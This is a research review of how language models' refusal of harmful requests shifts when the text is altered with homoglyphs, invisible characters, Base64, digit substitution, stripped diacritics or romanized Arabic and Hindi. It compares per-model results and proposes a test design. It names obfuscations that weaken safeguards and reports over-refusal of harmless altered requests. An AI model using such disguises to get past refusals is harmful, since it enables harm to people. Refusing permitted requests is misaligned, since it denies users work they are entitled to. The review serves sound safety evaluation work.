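Searching responses for stock phrases such as "I cannot" takes less compute than using a model as a judge, but it is much less reliable. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human labels and found that keyword matching agreed with them at a kappa of 0.37, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4o. A version of Mistral 7B that they trained on some of these labels reached 0.81, so a judge model doesn't have to be large.

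### Counting refusals lost and gained

A model can refuse plain and altered text at the same rate but refuse different requests in each. Suppose it refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in both forms. If it refuses the same 90 each time, someone who tries both forms gets answers to ten requests. If the ten it answers in altered text are all requests it refused in plain text, that person gets answers to 20.

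A paired comparison brings this out. Let b be the number of refusals lost (the model refused the plain version only) and c the number gained (it refused the altered version only). The exact McNemar test asks whether one direction is more common than chance would explain. If the alteration favoured neither direction, each change would be like a coin toss, so

p = 2 × the probability of at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses,

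with a maximum of 1. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, used the test to compare an early and a final version of the open model Tülu 3 on 100 harmful requests written with homoglyphs. Five outcomes changed, all from refusal to non-refusal, so p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. Seven changes in one direction would have given 0.016.

The test doesn't measure how many outcomes changed. In the example with ten refusals lost and ten gained, p is 1, although a fifth of the requests had a different outcome. A study should therefore report b and c as well as p.

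Some of these changes happen even when the prompt is not altered. When Zhang and colleagues repeated identical prompts with random sampling switched off, between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal labels still changed because of tiny rounding differences that depend on which prompts the computer processes together.

### LSR, a test with mismatched pairs

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on harmful requests in English and four West African languages. LSR compares languages rather than spellings, but its problems could arise in any paired test. With R_EN as the refusal rate in English and R_L as the rate in language L, Faruna defines the loss of refusal, called Refusal Centroid Drift, as

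RCD(L) = 1 − R_L / R_EN.

English requests had a refusal rate of about 90%. The last column below applies the formula to the other rates:

| Language | Refusal rate | Reported RCD | RCD by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The reported figures match the plain difference R_EN − R_L instead. With the English refusal rate at 90%, the two measures differ little, but they can differ a lot for a model that refuses less. If refusal falls from 20% to 10%, the formula gives a loss of 0.5 and subtraction gives 0.1.

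Each rate comes from only 14 requests, so one response moves it by 7 points, which is more than the gap between Hausa and Igala. For a true count of 5 refusals in 14, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%, which is too wide to rank the four languages.

The pairs also differ in framing. The English requests are blunt, while those in the other languages present the same kind of harm as history, folklore or role play. Faruna wanted to know whether the model responds to intent whatever the framing, and concludes that language is the main factor. But the paper gives no refusal rates for the framed requests in English, which would separate the effect of language from that of framing. Framing can have a large effect. In Xie and colleagues' English tests, role play alone changed fulfilment by −4 to +30 points.

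Faruna's program detects refusals by searching for English phrases, and it also counts any response under 20 words as a likely refusal. It would therefore record a long refusal in Yorùbá or a long off-topic answer as compliance, and a short harmful answer as a refusal. Faruna acknowledges most of these limits. LSR gives good reason to test these languages properly, but its percentages are not reliable estimates of how often Gemini gave harmful help.

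### The Quad-State study

Maddula had a language model write 300 harmful requests in English across six categories, including cybercrime and harassment. Maddula then used fixed rules to produce six altered forms of each request. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters responded once to each original and altered request, giving 300 × 7 × 5 = 10,500 responses, or 1,500 for each of the seven forms.

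| Form | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% | 0.00% |
| Emojis | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Homoglyphs | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% | 0.47% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Digits for letters | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% | 0.73% |
| Mixed alterations | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% | 0.73% |
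| Base64, a code for storing data as text | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% | 1.33% |

The last three forms nearly eliminated harmful compliance, mainly because the models could no longer read the requests. When digits replaced letters in "step-by-step", Mistral 7B misread the result as image dimensions, 573 by 573 pixels. Someone who measured only harmful compliance would conclude that these alterations make models safer.

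Homoglyphs caused far fewer misreadings. Harmful compliance fell by 6 points and comprehension failure rose by about the same amount, but the share of safe responses hardly changed, so a study that reported only that share would have found almost no effect. The paired results are more complicated than a direct shift from harmful answers to misreadings.

The 300 requests and five models give 1,500 pairs of plain and altered responses for each form. Maddula reports what became of the 343 harmful answers to plain text, and subtraction gives the rest of this table:

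| Harmful help given | Homoglyphs | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| On both versions | 207 | 240 |
| On plain text only | 136 | 103 |
| On altered text only | 46 | 18 |
| On neither | 1,111 | 1,139 |

With homoglyphs there were 253 harmful answers, 90 fewer than the 343 to the plain requests. Of the 253, 207 were to requests that had also received a harmful answer in plain form, and 46 were new. Of the other 136 requests that had received a harmful answer in plain form, 82 now received safe responses, 51 led to comprehension failures and 3 had indeterminate results.

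Plain text had produced only four comprehension failures, so at least 42 of the 46 new harmful answers replaced safe responses. The homoglyphs lowered the rate of harmful help, but someone who tried both versions would have received it in 389 of the 1,500 cases, compared with 343 for plain text alone.

Chance could explain some of the 46 new harmful answers, which amount to 4.0% of the 1,157 cases in which plain text had not produced one. Maddula sampled each response only once, and a second attempt at the same plain requests might also have produced some new harmful answers. Repeating the plain-text run would show how many.

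### One model behind most of the harm

The pooled percentages also hide large differences between models. This table gives the number of harmful answers to 300 requests, calculated from Maddula's percentages:

| Model | Plain text | Homoglyphs | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 273 | 176 | 247 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 31 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 29 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 10 | 5 |
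| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 7 | 0 |

Mistral 7B produced 85% of all the harmful answers in the study. With homoglyphs, its count fell by 97, while the combined count for the other four models rose from 70 to 77, for a net fall of 90. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Maddula found a significant change with homoglyphs only in Mistral. Mistral also accounts for 55 of the 95 comprehension failures. The 6-point fall therefore comes from one model that rarely refuses anything, and it does not show that homoglyphs make models safer in general. The small rises in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 were not significant, so they do not show that homoglyphs weaken refusal.

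Harmful answers from the two Gemma models fell from 58 to 6 when Maddula added invisible characters to the requests and wrapped them in a "How to" question. The fall was significant for each model, and there were no comprehension failures. The question is a more likely cause than the characters, because the same models gave only 4 harmful answers to the emoji version, which used a similar question without invisible characters. Xie and colleagues also found that phrasing a request as a question made six of their eight models help less, by up to 13 points.

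The invisible characters were in two blocks next to the request, so most of its words probably kept their usual tokens. This is a much milder test than that of Zhuo and colleagues, who put invisible characters between all the letters of maths problems. The study provides little evidence about how well refusal holds up when invisible characters break up the words of a request.

The homoglyph version has complications too. It ends with an emoji, and its replacements for lowercase *t* and *h* look like small capitals, so a reader would notice them. Given this version, Llama 3.1 8B wrote Cyrillic text in 23 of 300 cases, and Llama 3.2 3B sometimes began a refusal in Cyrillic before returning to English. A program that searches for English refusal phrases could miss such refusals.

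Maddula used compressed versions of the models, which may have made misreadings more common, and told three of the five to answer within 75 words. The study also included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the models kept refusing because the requests were harmful or because they contained unusual characters.

### Harmless requests written with look-alike letters

Zhang and colleagues did include harmless requests, testing 100 of them alongside 100 harmful ones on matching topics. They replaced every letter that has a close Cyrillic look-alike. Their main measure is the harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A gap near 1 means the model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones, while a gap of 0 means it refuses both kinds equally often.

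Their homoglyph prompts began with a sentence announcing that the request was encoded with homoglyphs. To separate the effect of this announcement from that of the letters, they also put it in front of ordinary text. Each cell below gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, then for harmless ones:

| Model | Plain text | Announcement, ordinary letters | Announcement, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
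| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

With homoglyphs, all four models refuse 88 to 98% of harmful requests, which would look safe on its own, but their refusal rates on harmless requests range from 33% to 99%. Llama's harm gap falls from 0.83 to about zero, meaning it refuses harmful and harmless requests at about the same rate. Most of that fall came from the announcement alone, which raised Llama's refusal of harmless requests from 10% to 83% before any letters were changed. In Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference, and the look-alike letters caused the fall.

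The models could mostly read the text. When Zhang and colleagues asked them to restate the harmful homoglyph requests in normal letters, the models succeeded on 88 to 98% of them. For Llama, Qwen and Mistral, success rates on harmless requests were within 2 points of those on harmful ones. Poor reading therefore can't explain most of the loss in the harm gap.

Zhang and colleagues' judge counted more kinds of response as refusals than Maddula's study did, including those that merely repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two other AI models labelled a sample of the responses and classed 49% and 63% of the judged refusals as repetition or irrelevance. The harm gap with homoglyphs barely changed when the researchers left out responses that repeated the request, but they did not run the same check for irrelevant ones. Llama's 99% is best read as the share of harmless requests that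 it failed to answer. Failing to answer affects the user in much the same way as refusing, but it is weaker evidence that safety training was the cause.

The researchers give no figures for harmful help because they discarded the results of the judge they had intended to use. It had flagged 61 to 70% of responses to harmless plain requests as successful attacks.

Results differed for a second set of look-alikes, the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematics. With the corresponding announcement, Tülu refused 44% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones, while Llama refused 59% and 41%. Mistral refused 100% of both because it could not read the letters, so its refusal rate reflects a failure to understand the requests. Results for Cyrillic look-alikes therefore don't predict results for mathematical ones, even in the same model.

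The two studies got very different results for Mistral 7B. With homoglyphs, the model gave harmful help on 59% of requests in Maddula's test but refused 91% in Zhang and colleagues' test. The studies used different requests and labels, and only one used a prompt that told the model about the encoding. The table above suggests that telling the model matters, since this alone raised Mistral's refusal of harmful requests from 37% to 60%.

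The experiments by Maddula and by Zhang and colleagues don't show how often a model refuses an ordinary user who pastes in a few Cyrillic letters by accident. Such a user would not announce the letters, which may affect only a word or two. Maddula did not announce the homoglyphs but tested no harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tested harmless requests but always announced the homoglyphs. Both studies replaced letters throughout the text.

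Few other studies alter harmless requests and report how often the model treats them as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that disguise requests and two benchmarks of over-refusal, and found only one that did.

### Leading commercial models

All the homoglyph results above come from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models generally read altered text better, which could help them recognize harm or carry out a disguised request. GPT-4o's higher fulfilment on two of SORRY-Bench's encodings is an early example of the second possibility.

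Developers' reports for 2026 give only indirect evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests with harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On the claude.ai website, which adds safety instructions, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. These tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic applies to the live product.

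Anthropic gives each of these results as a single figure for all seven languages, and it doesn't break down its results for harmful requests by spelling, script or encoding. If all seven languages counted equally, an overall rate of 94.67% could hide a rate of about 63% in one language, with 100% in the other six. Weak results on a few altered prompts in a large test would be even harder to detect. The figures are also one release old, since Anthropic replaced these models with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

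OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and they include role play and long persuasion as well as disguised text. A general improvement like this may well extend to look-alike characters, but it doesn't establish how often the model refuses harmful requests, or answers harmless ones, written with them.

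## Refusal when diacritics are removed, added or encoded differently

Published research does not seem to include a direct test of refusal on text with diacritics removed, added or stored in decomposed form, whether in Vietnamese, Yorùbá, Arabic, Hebrew, Turkish, Polish or Czech. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured refusal in standard Arabic, two dialects, Arabizi and noisy text, but left the effect of diacritics as "important future work". The nearest evidence comes from one experiment that may have accidentally removed the diacritics from Yorùbá text, and from tests of classifiers and tests using multiple-choice questions.

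### A possible test in Yorùbá and Scottish Gaelic

Ifebi and colleagues translated 385 harmful requests into 17 other languages, then transliterated the Romance-language versions into Cyrillic and the rest into Latin letters. Yorùbá and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so their diacritics are the only obvious thing for a converter to change.

Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 75% of the translated requests in Yorùbá and 90% in Scottish Gaelic. After transliteration, both figures fell to 0%. If transliteration did remove the diacritics, removing them made the model refuse every request.

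French also fell to 0%, but its text was converted to Cyrillic letters, not stripped of diacritics. In the paper's French example, *lettre* ("letter") becomes леттре, and the accented *à* keeps its accent. The conversion goes letter by letter rather than by sound, so *particulier* ("particular") becomes партицулиер, where ц, pronounced "ts", stands for a French k sound.

Stripped diacritics plausibly explain the Yorùbá and Scottish Gaelic results, but the paper shows no converted request in either language to confirm this. The romanized Chinese example supports the explanation because it has no tone marks, which suggests that the conversion program outputs plain letters. The Yorùbá result also supports it, because the researchers switched off random sampling, so unchanged requests should have given about 75% again.

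Other details make the 0% hard to trust, whatever the conversion did:

- Scottish Gaelic uses few marks, mainly a grave accent on long vowels. Losing it can change a word, as when *bàta* ("boat") becomes *bata* ("stick"), but most of a sentence survives. A fall from 90% to 0% is a very large effect for so small a change.
- The reported changes from English do not add up. Yorùbá is 38 points below the English rate on Qwen, so an outcome of 0% implies an English rate of 38%. Russian is 48 points below it, which requires an English rate of at least 48%.
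- A separate model, WildGuard, decided which responses were refusals. It may have counted replies such as "I don't understand this text".

The researchers also generated responses to the harmless counterpart of each request, but they report results only for the harmful requests. If Qwen also refused the harmless Yorùbá requests, it reached 0% by rejecting odd text rather than by recognizing harm. Without the harmless results, the 0% is not evidence that removing diacritics makes a model safer.

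### Several words, one spelling

Vietnamese shows how much meaning the marks can carry. All of these words become *ban* without them:

| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *bàn* | table |
| *bán* | to sell |
| *bạn* | friend |
| *bản* | copy |
| *bận* | busy |
| *bắn* | to shoot |

As with *igba*, removing the diacritics from Yorùbá *ọjọ́* ("day") and *òjò* ("rain") makes them identical, since both become *ojo*. Such overlaps are less frequent in Polish but can be awkward. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) gives the example of *kąt* ("angle"), which becomes *kat* ("executioner").

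*How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* found that four classifiers were much less accurate on text without diacritics. It scored them by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms in each category and is averaged across categories. Removing diacritics lowered the mean score by 9.5 to 15.5 points out of 100, compared with 2.9 to 4.5 for typing errors and about 1 or less for chat abbreviations.

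Stripping diacritics caused the larger loss, but it also changed 18.3% of the characters, while the typing errors changed only 4.9%. The loss per percent of characters changed was similar, at 0.5 to 0.8 points for stripping and 0.6 to 0.9 for typing errors. Stripping seems to do so much damage in Vietnamese mainly because nearly every word has diacritics.

### Safety classifiers on unmarked text

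One of the Vietnamese datasets, ViHSD, tests hate speech detection, which is closer to refusal than sorting student feedback is. JEV, the best of the four classifiers overall, scored 16.1 points lower on ViHSD without diacritics. Another classifier, GLiNER, lost only 0.02 points, but it had labelled 6,678 of the 6,680 original comments as hate, so its score had little room to fall.

By contrast, a Polish study found that removing diacritics had little effect. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) presents a small classifier that checks prompts for five kinds of harm, such as crime and self-harm. On 520 harmful prompts, removing diacritics changed about 68 of its 2,600 decisions (2.6%), compared with 5.5% for look-alike letters and 14.6% for repeated letters.

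The classifier probably benefited from Polish having fewer marks than Vietnamese, and from its training data, in which Górski and colleagues had included copies of the texts with altered diacritics. Their test therefore shows that a classifier can learn to handle missing marks, but not how well one handles them without such training. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test could not measure whether removing diacritics makes the classifier flag harmless prompts.

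*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) also altered Polish diacritics, but mixed these changes at random with typing and scanning errors, making up to 20 changes per sentence. The score of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, for separating safe from unsafe text fell from 0.84 to 0.75 out of 1. Because the changes were mixed, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the diacritics. In addition, most of the test texts were answers written by models rather than requests.

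### Where the unmarked form is the normal one

Removing marks takes Vietnamese and Polish away from their standard spelling. In Arabic and Hebrew, the standard spelling already leaves most marks out, since fluent readers supply the vowels themselves. Elgamal, Obeid and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Diacritics in the Wild*, collected the marks that writers do include. Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diacritics Matter?*, summarize the counts:

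| Type of Arabic text | Words with at least one mark |
|---|---|
| Children's books | 82.6% |
| Poetry | 53.8% |
| Novels | 5.6% |
| ChatGPT's responses | 5.3% |
| United Nations documents | 1.4% |
| News | 1.3% |

Web text presumably resembles news more than children's books, so a harmful request in fully marked Arabic would be less like most training examples than the same request without marks.

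Yorùbá falls between these cases. Its standard spelling requires tone marks and underdots, and a letter such as *ọ́* needs both. Many keyboards make these marks tedious to type, so people often omit some or all of them in everyday online writing. A model has probably been trained on both kinds of spelling, in unknown proportions. A safety test in standard spelling may therefore use a form that many users seldom type.

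### What full marking does to Arabic models

Inoue and colleagues measured the effect of marks on accuracy, though not on refusal. They gave nine models three sets of multiple-choice questions in the original form, with all marks removed, and with marks added to nearly every word by a program. The most relevant set is AraTrust, 522 questions about trustworthiness. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

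| Model | Original | Marks removed | Fully marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.7 | 85.1 | 83.1 |
| Fanar 9B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 83.3 | 62.1 |
| Jais 13B | 79.5 | 78.7 | 56.5 |
| Average of all nine | 81.9 | 81.9 | 72.0 |

The unchanged average after removal is weak evidence by itself, because only 1.2% of the words in AraTrust had any marks to remove. A set of school exam questions gives a better test. Among the 2,437 questions that contained at least one mark, removal lowered average accuracy only from 65.5% to 65.2%, so Arabic models evidently work well without marks. Full marking lowered accuracy on the same questions to 55.5%.

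The marking program got about one word in nine wrong, so incorrect marks could explain some of the drop in scores. But they can't have made the questions unanswerable, since GPT-4o scored as well as before on AraTrust with the same marked text. Longer token sequences don't explain the pattern, since full marking increased tokens per word by a larger factor for Qwen3 than for Llama, but Llama lost 21 points and Qwen3 lost under 2. Differences in training are a more likely cause, but the experiment did not test them.

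A model that chooses a wrong answer to a safety question may still refuse harmful requests. But the results suggest that some small models have trouble reading Arabic with full diacritics and are likely to misunderstand it.

### Predictions for refusal

The mechanics of encoding and the evidence on reading support some predictions. None of them is a finding about refusal.

The firmest prediction is for decomposed text. If the software applies NFC before tokenizing, any difference in refusal between composed and decomposed requests must come from chance or a fault elsewhere. Without normalization, the effect on refusal depends on how much decomposed text was in the model's training data. For a large model, there may well have been enough for it to treat both forms alike.

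Stripping is harder to predict because it removes information. Take a sentence containing *ban*, and suppose for simplicity that it can only mean *bắn* ("to shoot") or *bạn* ("friend"). By Bayes' rule, the odds of the two readings are

odds of *bắn* against *bạn* = (how often each word occurs) × (how well each fits the rest of the sentence),

with both factors written as ratios. If "friend" were 50 times as common as "shoot", the rest of the sentence would have to fit "shoot" more than 50 times as well before the violent reading became the likelier one. The other words in a harmful request often do that easily. When they don't, a model that follows these odds will choose the common, harmless word, then answer a request that nobody made.

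The same calculation applies to over-refusal. A harmless sentence about a friend could trigger a refusal if the model read *ban* as "shoot", but the more common word, "friend", is again the more likely reading. Over-refusal should be more likely when the harmful word is the more common of the two, or when the model reacts to an alarming spelling without weighing the context. Polish *kąt* ("angle") is a possible case because removing the diacritic produces *kat* ("executioner"), though a geometry question would still contain plenty of evidence that the word means "angle".

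| Change | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed, tokenizer normalizes | No effect | No effect |
| Decomposed, no normalization | Refusal may weaken if such tokens were rare in training | Possible misreading |
| Stripped, key word still clear | Little effect if the model has seen unmarked text | Little effect |
| Stripped, key word ambiguous | Fewer refusals, mostly through misreading | Off-topic answers, occasional over-refusal |
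| Marks added to Arabic or Hebrew | Fewer refusals in models that read marked text badly | Misreading, or refusal of text that looks odd |

The last row also covers a case where the model reads the marked text correctly but still fails to refuse, as mismatched generalization would predict.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A good test would write every request in four forms: as people usually type it, with no marks, fully marked in composed form, and fully marked in decomposed form. In some languages two or more of these coincide, as these harmless words show:

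| Word | Usually typed | No marks | Fully marked | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese "table" | *bàn* | *ban* | *bàn* | b, a, U+0300, n |
| Yorùbá "day" | *ọjọ́*, *ọjọ* or *ojo* | *ojo* | *ọjọ́* | o, U+0323, j, o, U+0323, U+0301 |
| Arabic "book" | كتاب | كتاب | كِتَاب | same as fully marked |
| Hebrew "hello" | שלום | שלום | שָׁלוֹם | same as fully marked |

Vietnamese, Yorùbá, Arabic and Hebrew cover the main ways diacritics can change. Vietnamese and Yorùbá can be used to test both removing diacritics and encoding them as separate characters, while Arabic and Hebrew are mainly useful for testing added marks. Tests in Polish, Czech or Turkish would show whether the results hold for languages with fewer diacritics.

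For Arabic, the stripping function should keep the hamza on letters such as أ, because leaving it out counts as a spelling error, as Inoue and colleagues point out. The researchers should also put the marks in the same order in every form, because Gorman and Pinter found the same Arabic word in two corpora with its doubling mark and vowel mark in opposite orders.

Native speakers should write or correct the versions with diacritics. Software could produce a first draft, but Toyin, Magdy and Aldarmaki (2026) found in *Are LLMs Good Text Diacritizers?* that smaller language models hallucinate when they add diacritics to Arabic and Yorùbá.

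Each harmful request should be paired with a harmless one written in the same four forms. Some of the harmless requests should contain words, such as *bạn*, that look the same as a harmful word once diacritics are removed, because over-refusal is most likely with these words. The rest could follow Zbib and colleagues' set for comparing forms of Arabic, which has 250 ordinary harmless requests and 270 on sensitive subjects.

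It will be hard to find models that refuse most harmful Yorùbá requests written in the usual form. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), six models together refused only 9% of hateful Yorùbá prompts, probably because the models understood the prompts poorly. *TukaBench* (2026) found that switching from English to African languages did not consistently produce more harmful answers. The switch more consistently led to a sharp rise in responses that neither refused nor helped. The experiment therefore needs a separate label for responses that misread the request, and a separate test of whether the model can read the text, like the one Bin Safi used for romanized text.

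The number of requests depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Let b be the share of harmful requests that lose their refusal in the altered form, and c the share that gain one. For a paired comparison, the approximate number needed is

n = (1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √(b + c − (b − c)²))² / (b − c)².

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold. If 15% of requests lose their refusal and 5% gain one, n is about 155, so the 200 requests Bin Safi used for each script would be enough. If only 10% lose their refusal and 5% still gain one, n rises to about 470. Comparing three altered forms with the usual one requires a stricter threshold, so 1.96 becomes 2.39 and n in this second case rises to about 630.

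A practical target is therefore 650 harmful requests per language, each paired with a harmless one. Testing these in four forms would produce 5,200 responses from each model per language. The usual form should also be run a second time to measure chance variation. Human labellers should check a sample from every form. In the audit by Zbib and colleagues, the judge's accuracy was between 87.5% and 95% on standard, dialect and noisy Arabic, but 77.5% on Arabizi.

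At least one model should use a tokenizer that applies NFC, such as Qwen 3's. That model must give the same results on composed and decomposed text, apart from random variation. If it doesn't, the test itself is faulty, most likely because some software skips the normalization.

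## Refusal on romanized text

Researchers have tested refusal directly on romanized text, but not on text with missing diacritics. Small open models refuse far fewer harmful requests when Arabic or Hindi is written in Latin letters. In place of most of the lost refusals, the models produce off-topic text, and researchers disagree about why.

### Who writes in Latin letters

Early mobile phones handled Arabic script badly, so people typed Arabic with Latin letters and digits. This way of writing, called Arabizi, remained in use after those phones were replaced. For *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues surveyed 189 Arabic speakers in 2025. People who defended Arabizi mostly said that it is faster to type, lets them mix languages without switching keyboards, and suits informal chat. Some use it with relatives or learners who can't read Arabic script.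 Critics worried that it weakens people's Arabic. More respondents had reduced their use of Arabizi than had increased it, especially in Egypt, where ten had stopped using it. The survey spread through social media and research mailing lists, so its results represent students and researchers better than Arabic speakers in general.

Roman Urdu is Urdu written in Latin letters, often mixed with English. It is common in everyday messages in Pakistan, where Urdu is usually written in a script related to the Arabic one. Hindi speakers often write this way too. Annotators in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) described Latin letters as the dominant way to write mixed Hindi and English informally.

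Few studies count how often people write to chat services in romanized text. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) counted it in a sample of WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal health organization. In that sample, 702 of 860 Hindi messages and 383 of 523 Telugu messages were in Latin letters. A safety test written only in Devanagari would not cover the script used in most of those Hindi messages.

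### Reversible and unstandardized spelling

ITRANS, a reversible romanization scheme for Devanagari, turns पानी ("water") into *pAnI*, with capitals for the long vowels. A program can turn *pAnI* back into पानी using only the scheme's rules. Arabic also has reversible schemes, such as Buckwalter's, which pairs each Arabic character with one Latin character. People chatting in Hindi are more likely to type *pani* or *paani*, which don't record the length of every vowel.

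No fixed rule converts between Arabic script and Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, because a word can have many spellings and a spelling can stand for several words. Keleg and colleagues cite a corpus of Algerian comments that contained 69 versions of *in sha' Allah* ("God willing"). The spelling *matar* can mean "airport" or "rain".

The conventions also differ by country:

| Arabic | Algeria | Morocco | Lebanon |
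|---|---|---|---|
| رقيق ("thin"), most common spelling | r9i9 | r9i9 | r2i2 |
| Letter that the digit 8 can stand for | ه (h) | ه (h) | غ (gh) |

Even so, Arabizi spelling is far from random. For each word in the survey, between 13 and 29 people on average gave only about four to seven different spellings.

This difference helps experimenters rule out one cause of failure. A model may misread Arabizi because it has never seen that spelling or because the spelling is ambiguous. ITRANS loses no information, so ambiguity can't explain a failure there. Bin Safi argues that a lack of romanized Hindi in training can't explain it either, because the mapping can be worked out from the script. That seems too strong, because a model has to learn the mapping's rules from examples, unlike a program, which is given them.

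### What models write instead of refusing

*Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024) found that two commercial models of the time refused far fewer harmful requests in Arabizi than in Arabic script, although most of the responses that weren't refusals showed that the model had misunderstood the request.

Bin Safi's *Recoverable but Unused* examines the effect in much more detail. Ten open models received the same 200 harmful requests in each form. The table shows the average percentage of each kind of response:

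| Response | Arabic script | Arabizi | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi in ITRANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 93.2% | 25.4% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Stays on topic | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| Is about something else | 1.2% | 64.2% | 1.4% | 57.5% |
| Is unusable | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

When requests were written in Arabizi instead of Arabic script, refusal fell by 67.8 points, and on-topic responses also fell slightly. When they were written in ITRANS instead of Devanagari, refusal fell by 60.7 points and on-topic responses rose by only 2.9. Off-topic or unusable text replaced nearly all the lost refusals.

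Specific, usable harmful content appeared in at most 4.5% of any model's responses to a rewritten form, compared with a maximum of 5.0% for the ordinary forms. By this measure, romanization did not make the models more dangerous. The short limit on response length could hide some harm. In a check with longer responses, the maximum was 4.0%, but the check covered only five models and 50 requests per form.

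The results varied widely between models. Gemma 2 2B went from refusing 92% of requests in Arabic to 4% in Arabizi, while Gemma 3 27B, the largest model, went from 97% to 74%. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, still refused 56% of the Arabizi requests and 59% of the ITRANS ones, but it had trouble reading ITRANS. When Bin Safi asked it to convert ITRANS to Devanagari, it came roughly close on only 22.5% of the requests. It probably reacted to a few recognizable words or to the odd appearance of the text.

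Refusal rates for harmless romanized requests would help tell these apart. Bin Safi tested such requests but doesn't report how often the models refused them. Zbib and colleagues report this for Arabizi. Before any extra safety training, their five models refused between 22.9% and 83.8% of harmful requests, but the two that refused most also refused 45.0% and 49.6% of harmless ones.

### Testing comprehension without a response

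An off-topic response suggests that the model misread the request. Earlier studies often measured reading by counting the responses that either refused the request or addressed it, which Bin Safi calls engagement. This counts every refusal as proof of reading, even when the model refused only because the text looked strange. Bin Safi therefore added two tests in which the model has no opportunity to refuse.

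In the first, the model rewrites the request in its usual script, and a program compares the result with the correct text character by character. For ITRANS, five of six models produced text that was at least half similar for more than 97% of the requests, though that is a lenient threshold. A model could also convert the letters without understanding the sentence.

The second test is multiple choice and measures meaning more directly:

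1. The model sees a romanized request and four possible meanings in the usual script. The three wrong options are the requests most similar to the right one in wording and length.
2. A program reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D. The model writes nothing.
3. The program repeats the question with the right answer in each of the four positions, because small models tend to favour one letter. Fifty requests give 200 trials.
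4. As a check on the format, the model must also be able to pick out an exact copy of a text more than 90% of the time. Bin Safi discards the results of any model that can't.

This test covered six models on Arabizi, ITRANS, and English with digits in place of some letters. Twelve of the 18 combinations of model and writing style passed the format check. In all twelve, the model identified the meaning of the request more often than it engaged with the request, by 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points.

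These gaps are somewhat too large, because a model that guesses gets 25% on the test but would score nothing on engagement. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly, the share it knows is

known = (score − 25%) / 75%.

The table applies this correction to the romanized results:

| Model | Form | Test score | Corrected for guessing | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Arabizi | 78.5% | 71% | 4% |
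| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabizi | 76.5% | 69% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | Arabizi | 85.5% | 81% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arabizi | 42.0% | 23% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | ITRANS | 80.5% | 74% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | ITRANS | 96.5% | 95% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ITRANS | 95.0% | 93% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | ITRANS | 97.5% | 97% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ITRANS | 55.5% | 41% | 32% |

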